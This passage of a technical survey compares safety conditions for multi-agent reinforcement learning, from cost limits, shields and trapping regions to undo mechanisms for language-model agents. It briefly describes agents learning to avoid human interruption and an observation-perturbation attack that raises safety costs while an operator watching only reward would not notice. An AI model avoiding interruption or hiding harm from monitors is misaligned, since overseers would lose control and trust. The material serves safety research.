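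The game's payoffs support the claim for agents that treat their partner's policy as fixed. If the partner cooperates with probability *x* whatever the agent does, defecting earns 1 + 4*x* points on average and cooperating earns 3*x*. Defecting is better for every *x*, so two such learners move toward mutual defection and return to it after any accidental cooperation. Liu and colleagues also note that if both players keep their ordinary regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection.

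Learners that take the partner's reaction into account need not get stuck in mutual defection. If both players are defecting, the partner plays tit-for-tat, and the agent starts to cooperate, the agent loses one point in the next round (0 instead of 1) and then gains two in every round after that (3 instead of 1). But an agent that explores by cooperating in a random 5% of rounds will cooperate in both of two consecutive rounds only about once in 400 tries, so it may take a long time to discover this gain.

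Both players are free to cooperate in any round, so mutual defection is not a trap in the sense used for MDPs. The way they learn brings them back to it, and some researchers describe this as a trapping region in the space of joint policies. Akbir mentions a possible way out called *opponent shaping*, in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other agent learns. According to the essay, this so far works only if the agent knows the other's parameters or learning method. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, players that minimized the new forms of regret reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt. The stag hunt is an easier test, because cooperation is already the best reply to a partner who cooperates.

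### Interruptions that other agents learn from

The δ-safe condition assumes that somebody can recall the agent, but a learning agent may learn that avoiding recalls earns it more reward. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not stop it from learning a policy that would be optimal without them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows why this definition also needs rewriting for several learners.

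In their example, two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though this carries a small penalty. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so a method that only protects each car from learning about its own interruptions would not help.

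The original definition also refers to an optimal policy, but with several learners, an agent has no optimal policy until we specify what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead set conditions on the learning process. Interruptions must not prevent the agents from trying every joint action in every state infinitely often. Given the current state, joint action and estimates, the agents' next update to their estimates must also not depend on the probability of interruption.

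Agents that observe every agent's actions can meet these conditions with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. As with the drifting model, this works because the consequences of a joint action stay fixed even when interruptions change how often the agents take it. Agents that see only their own actions fail to meet the conditions. Suppose two agents earn a point when they choose the same action, and agent B picks action 0 on 95% of steps. If operators force B to take action 1 on half of all steps, A's chance of earning a point with action 0 falls from 0.95 to 0.475. A cannot tell that interruptions caused the drop, so it learns a lower value for action 0.

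El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by sending all agents a signal whenever any agent is interrupted, so they can discard what they observed on that step. In large groups, this can mean discarding much of the agents' experience. If operators interrupt each of ten agents independently on 10% of steps, the agents have to discard about 65% of it. Even where the updates meet the conditions, interruptions can influence which of several stable outcomes the group settles into, because they make some joint actions more frequent than others. The model also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so the results do not cover an interruption that comes too late to prevent permanent damage.

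## Definitions used instead for several learners

Researchers who train several agents together seldom require each agent to be able to return to where it started. Instead, they limit costs, block dangerous combinations of actions, bound where the learning process can go, or undo changes that turn out badly. Each of these conditions depends on an assumption about the other agents, and most allow an agent to get stuck.

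### Cost limits in a constrained stochastic game

A designer can add costs to a stochastic game in the same way as to an MDP. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual version for agents that share a reward. Each agent *i* has a cost Cⁱ(s, **a**), where **a** is the joint action, and a limit cⁱ. The joint policy π should maximize the expected team reward, subject to

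E_π[Σ γᵗ Cⁱ(sₜ, **a**ₜ)] ≤ cⁱ for every agent *i*.

A limit on the team's total cost is weaker than separate limits for each robot that add up to the same total. Two robots with expected costs of 0.9 and 0.1 meet a team limit of 1, but the first violates a limit of 0.5 per robot.

Because each cost depends on the joint action, one agent can push another over its limit. The effect of several agents changing their actions together can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zhu, Jiang and Kong measure this difference by taking the change in expected cost when several agents change their actions at once, then subtracting the changes each agent would have caused alone. At the gate with two keys, suppose both robots turn the left key and locking the gate costs 1. If either robot alone switches to the right key, the gate locks, so each switch adds 1. If both switch, the gate opens and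 the cost stays at zero. The difference is 0 − (1 + 1) = −2.

The difference can also be positive. For example, it is +1 if either of two robots can safely enter a narrow corridor alone but they collide when both enter. A designer who tests one robot at a time will miss this collision. The definition shows that costs can fail to separate by agent, but not how often this happens in practice.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong use this coupling to attack trained teams. Their attacker slightly alters what a few agents observe, choosing alterations that make the agents' combined actions raise the safety cost even if the rest of the team tries to compensate. In their tests, the attack raised costs more than earlier attacks did but barely changed the team's reward, so an operator monitoring only the reward would not notice it. Their upper bound on the added cost grows with the square of the number of affected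 agents and linearly with the size of the alterations.

A team that met its limits in training can therefore exceed them once a few members act differently. As with one agent, meeting the limits also does not guarantee that the team can return to earlier states, because a stuck team may still stay within the limits. Some training methods do not guarantee that the limits will be met at all. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, say that MAPPO-Lagrangian lacks this guarantee and that MACPO, another method for cooperative teams, requires a lot of computation.

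### Shields and contracts

A *shield* is a program that stops an agent from choosing any action that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. It operates during and after training. A central shield can check the agents' joint action, but it has to control every agent's options at every step. Separate shields avoid this but also block some good options.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the loss with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). A central shield allows all three safe joint actions. If each agent instead has its own shield, which allows only actions that are safe whatever the teammate does, neither agent can choose 1 and only (0, 0) is left, the same problem the freezing robot had. But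 if agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose either action, so the team can earn the reward for (1, 0).

Adalat and colleagues call a set of such promises, one for each agent, a contract. Each promise is a formula in a restricted form of linear temporal logic, where any violation shows within finitely many steps. The rule "always turn the left key" would be a suitable promise for each robot at the gate. A contract is valid if the promises together imply the team's safety requirement and the agents can keep all of them from the starting state onward.

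To check whether the agents can keep their promises, the algorithm starts with a list of every state in which no agent has broken one. In each state, it looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent, such that every combination of permitted actions leads to a state still on the list, whatever happens by chance. It removes the states where no such sets exist and repeats the search until the list stops changing. If the starting state is still on the list, each agent's sets of permitted actions become its shield.

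Agent 1's shield may rely on a promise from agent 2 while agent 2's shield relies on a promise from agent 1. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues avoided this circularity by putting the agents in order and letting each rely only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues can allow it because they check all the promises together. They prove that if every agent takes only actions its shield permits, the team never violates the requirement, whatever the agents learn within those limits and even if their policies drift. The guarantee also requires the model to include every transition that can occur, though its probabilities need not be right.

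One of their six test tasks, Pressure Plate, includes a return condition. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates, while a third, the runner, goes through the doors to a goal. Until the team reaches the goal, the runner must have a route back to the near side whenever it is in or beyond a door. Linear temporal logic cannot in general express the ability to return, but here the software computes whether a route exists from each state, and the formula uses the result as a label.

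Without promises, a holder might step off its plate at any time, so the runner's shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways. The contract commits the holders to their plates until the team reaches the goal, so the runner can go through with its way back open. This is a form of cooperative return in which the cooperation is specified in advance. However, the route calculation ignores teammates who might block the way. The requirement also ends at the goal, so the runner could be stuck there afterwards.

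Adalat and colleagues ran each learning method three times per task, for a million steps per run. In three of the six tasks, including Pressure Plate, separate shields could not enforce the full requirement without promises. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with separate shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a shield. For a task with a line of cars, the search covered 12,001 contracts, of which 22 were valid. For Pressure Plate it covered only two, of which one was valid. The Pressure Plate test therefore shows that a contract can protect a way back, but gives little evidence that the search would find such a contract among thousands.

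### Regions that learning cannot leave

Shields restrict what agents do while they learn. In *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023) instead ask whether the learning process will stay among acceptable policies without any intervention. They write the joint policy as a list of numbers *x*, which all the learners together update by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γF(xₜ),

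where γ is now the step size, not a discount rate. A *trapping region* is a closed and bounded set of joint policies for which every update from inside the set, or from its edge, ends strictly inside. Learning that starts there never leaves, even if it never settles down. A trap in this sense is desirable only if all the policies in it are acceptable.

If *F* is continuous and the steps are small enough, it is sufficient to check that updates on the edge point inward. Czechowski and Oliehoek give an example with two learners, one controlling a number ψ and the other a number θ. The first minimizes ψ⁴ + εψθ and the second minimizes θ⁴ − εψθ. Their only equilibrium is (0, 0), but the updates push them away from it and into a cycle.

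For ε = 0.04, the square in which ψ and θ both lie between −0.2 and 0.2 is nevertheless a trapping region. On the side where ψ = 0.2, the first learner moves in the direction −(4ψ³ + εθ) = −0.032 − 0.04θ. This is between −0.04 and −0.024 for every θ in the square, so ψ always falls. The same calculation works for the other three sides.

Czechowski and Oliehoek's more practical test simulates four intersections, 200 meters apart. Each traffic light runs on a 60-second cycle and learns how many seconds of green to give one direction, with the rest going to the other. The lights learn separately, each trying to reduce the waiting time on its own roads. Czechowski and Oliehoek wanted every direction to keep at least 20 seconds of green, so they tested the region in which all four learned green times are between 20 and 40 seconds.

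No formula for *F* was available, so they sampled 125 points on each of the region's eight faces and simulated two hours of traffic for each evaluation. All the sampled updates pointed inward, and in four learning runs that began on the edge, the lights stayed inside the region. The check took about half an hour on 32 processors, whereas 500 steps of learning took about eight hours. But sampling can miss a spot where updates point outward. It can prove there is no such spot only if *F* changes slowly enough between the sampled points, and nobody knew how fast *F* could change in the traffic simulation.

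The number of points also grows quickly with the number of intersections. With five values per intersection, four intersections need 1,000 points, but ten would need about 39 million. And the designer has to know, or be able to simulate, how every agent learns, because one driver or trader with a different algorithm changes *F* and invalidates the check.

A trapping region contains policies, not physical states, so it does not by itself guarantee that agents can return home. If a designer also verified that they can return under every joint policy in the region, learning could not remove that ability. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition does not provide this guarantee when partners learn.

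### Gaussian processes with other rovers around

Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeMDP to several agents and keep a version of its return requirement. Each agent knows how its own actions move it and sees where the others are, but does not know their policies. It has to avoid both states whose unknown safety value is below a threshold *h* and jointly unsafe combinations of positions, such as two rovers in the same spot.

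As in SafeMDP, the agent gradually enlarges a set of trusted states. Here it adds a state if some action there leads back into the set with probability at least τ and a cautious estimate of the next state's expected safety value is at least *h*. An action then qualifies if it meets the same safety threshold and keeps the agent in the enlarged set with probability at least τ. Since τ applies to each step, the risk can accumulate on the way back. At τ = 0.95, an agent 20 steps out is guaranteed only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of returning.

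This calculation leaves out the other agents. The model assumes that they cannot affect where an agent's actions take it, so no agent can close a door or use up a charger. But if another rover parks in the only canyon that leads home, the first rover's return calculation stays the same, even though following the route would now mean a collision.

A separate test covers joint safety. The agent models each other agent's behavior from that agent's past actions, assuming the other agent mixes two common exploration strategies. It then estimates the chance that the next step will be jointly safe and requires this to be at least *c*. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that looking one step ahead is not enough when a collision several steps away is already unavoidable.

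If no action passes all the tests, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk of a jointly unsafe next step, even if it can't return afterwards. So in a crowd, the agent drops the return requirement just when other agents make it hard to satisfy.

In the main experiment, a simulated rover explored a 100-square-meter patch of Mars among 19 learning agents that did not try to avoid collisions. Each of ten runs had 20 episodes of 50 steps. The new method was much safer than a version of SafeMDP that ignored the other agents, but it discovered slightly fewer new states. In another test, two simulated quadcopters carried an item they would lose if they moved too far apart. The method kept the item safe for longer than a learner that only received penalties for unsafe states.

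The experiments' settings make it hard to treat these results as evidence about the rovers' ability to return. With *c* = 0.7, a rover could take an action with an estimated 30% risk of a jointly unsafe next step. The experiments also used τ = 1, although each movement had a normally distributed error. This error can carry a rover out of any bounded region, so no action keeps it inside with probability exactly 1. If the condition were applied exactly, the set of returnable states would never grow, so the software must have applied it approximately or fallen back on its rule for when nothing passes.

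### Limits on a whole population

Modeling every other agent separately becomes impractical in a large fleet. Jusup and colleagues replace the individuals with their distribution μₜ, which gives the share of the population in each part of the state space at step *t*. They assume infinitely many identical, cooperative agents that all follow the same policy. This *mean-field* approximation lets a designer plan for one representative agent, and the safety condition becomes

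h(μₜ) ≥ C at every step,

where *h* measures how safe a distribution is and *C* is a threshold. The measure can, for instance, be entropy, which is highest when the agents are evenly spread out.

The agents do not know in advance how their actions affect their movements, so the planner can only predict μₜ from a learned model. Jusup and colleagues therefore add a margin to *C*. If the true distribution is within 0.05 of the predicted one, and *h* changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, a margin of 0.1 is enough. The margin shrinks as more data improve the predictions. If the initial distribution is safe, the population stays safe with high probability during learning too.

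Their main test simulates the repositioning of idle ride-hailing vehicles in Shenzhen during three evening peak hours, using trips recorded in 2016. The fleet is rewarded for matching the pattern of demand, which has 67% of the maximum entropy. The safety condition requires 85%, so that people in quieter districts can also get a ride. After 80 simulated days, the learned policy matched one computed with full knowledge of the vehicles' movements, and the fleet met the condition throughout the evening. When the condition was not imposed, the fleet followed demand closely and did not meet the 85% requirement.

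For example, in a city with four equal districts, if one has 70% of the vehicles and the others have 10% each, the entropy is 68% of the maximum. If one has 55% and the others have 15% each, it is 85%. But a split of 32%, 32%, 32% and 4% reaches 88%, so the condition still permits quite poor service in one district.

The condition does not require that any particular vehicle be able to return. If one vehicle out of a million breaks down, μₜ hardly changes, and in an infinite population it does not change at all. The population also does not have to return to an earlier distribution, whereas the scooter fleet of Marin Moreno and Brégère does.

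### Never causing a crash

A car in traffic cannot even guarantee that it will avoid collisions. If other cars surround it on a highway, it cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed *responsibility-sensitive safety*, which requires that a self-driving car never cause a crash. To make "cause" precise, they specify duties for all drivers, such as keeping a safe distance, and limits on what each driver may expect of the others.

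Suppose a car is driving at speed *v* behind another at speed *w*. The front car may brake suddenly, but at a rate of at most *B*. The rear car takes a time *r* to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The safe distance is

vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels. At 20 meters per second for both cars, with *r* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 meters per second squared, this comes to 56.5 meters. If the front car could stop dead, it would be 81.5 meters.

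The limit on the front car's braking thus shortens the gap by 25 meters. It is a compromise between planning for the worst case and trusting everyone to make room. Nobody causes a crash if all drivers fulfill their duties, but if one driver fails to, a blameless driver's car can still be wrecked. The definition therefore settles who is responsible for a crash but does not guarantee a car's safety.

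### Undoing what language-model agents do

Agents that manage software can often reverse their actions, which allows a stronger form of return. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents to repair failures in cloud computing systems. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and a fourth can undo the attempted fix.

They measure the severity of a system's state as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. The system records its state before each attempted fix, which can use at most 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one of their examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair and then falls to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, it rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back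 to 15.

The severity between attempts therefore never exceeds its initial value. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, STRATUS moves its home state, since each attempt starts from the latest accepted state. But in STRATUS the accumulated damage has a limit, at least as far as the severity score captures it. This limit does not apply during an attempt, and customers may notice the rise from 15 to 30 before the undo agent reverses it.

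Chen and colleagues assume that undoing always restores the recorded state exactly. To support this assumption, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially when an action has effects outside the system. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents, partly because it could try again after a bad repair.

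The guarantee also requires that only one agent change the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, and Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover simultaneous writers. Suppose agent A records that a service has three running copies and shuts them all down to repair it. Meanwhile, agent B needs more capacity and sets the number to five. If A's repair fails and the software restores the recorded state, the service goes back to three copies and B's change is lost.

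*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a recovery system that also avoids the problem, by running its planning agents one after another. The agents can propose only seven types of action, and a separate program checks each proposed action before carrying it out.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows agents to write at the same time and aims for *serializability*, which means that the result is the same as if the agents had run one after another in some order. The paper shows how serializability can fail without any agent making a mistake. Agent A lists the services running a faulty version of some software and repairs three of them. Agent B makes a trial copy of one of these services, but reads the service's version just before A repairs it. The copy did not exist when A made its list, so it keeps the faulty version. In either serial order, the copy would have had the correct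 version. A severity score like the one in STRATUS would not reveal the error, because the copy serves no customers yet and triggers no alert.

CoAgent fixes an order for the agents at the start and lets them all work at once. Before each change, it registers an action that would reverse the change. If changes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right order. If a change affects something another agent has already read, CoAgent notifies that agent, which decides whether its plan still makes sense and repairs the affected part.

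In ten workloads where agents interfered with each other, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness achieved by running them one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast. Agents without coordination succeeded in only 13% of trials. The guarantee assumes that a notified agent correctly judges which of its actions the change affects. With an inexpensive model, agents misjudged a notification's relevance in 5% of trials. Serializability also does not ensure return, because a final state that the agents could have reached by taking turns may still be one that nobody can leave.

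Some effects have no exact inverse. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, distinguish the state of an agent, of the program that coordinates the agents, and of external systems. The coordinating program can restore its own records. But once an agent has put a new service online, others may already be using it, and a further action can at best compensate for the effects. An agent's working memory is also hard to restore after a crash, because it results from the model's earlier outputs and cannot be recomputed exactly. Reversing a change in a database does not remove the changed value from the memory of an agent that has already read it.

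Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything each agent reads and writes, so that software can detect conflicts. In one programming task, running agents in parallel cut the time by about 40% but produced faulty code, because the plan left out some dependencies. With a corrected plan, the agents produced working code and were still 1.23 times as fast as when run one at a time.

### How the conditions compare

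| Condition | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the other agents | Ability to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limits (Zhu, Jiang and Kong) | expected costs stay within their limits, if training succeeds | they keep to the trained joint policy | none |
| Contract shields (Adalat and colleagues) | the team never violates its requirement | they all use their shields | only if the requirement includes it |
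| Trapping region (Czechowski and Oliehoek) | learning stays in a chosen set of joint policies | they follow known learning rules | none |
| Gaussian-process planning (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh) | probable safety on the next step, when some action passes the tests | their behavior fits a simple model, and they cannot affect the agent's movements | considered for each agent alone, and dropped if no action passes |
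| Mean-field limit (Jusup and colleagues) | the population's distribution stays safe with high probability | they are identical and share one policy | none for individuals |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety | the car never causes a crash | they stay within stated limits, or take the blame | none |
| STRATUS (Chen and colleagues) | severity between attempts never exceeds its initial value | only one of them makes changes at a time | exact, after a failed attempt |
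| CoAgent (Lyu and colleagues) | the result matches some serial order | they follow the protocol and judge notifications correctly | single changes only, to correct their order |
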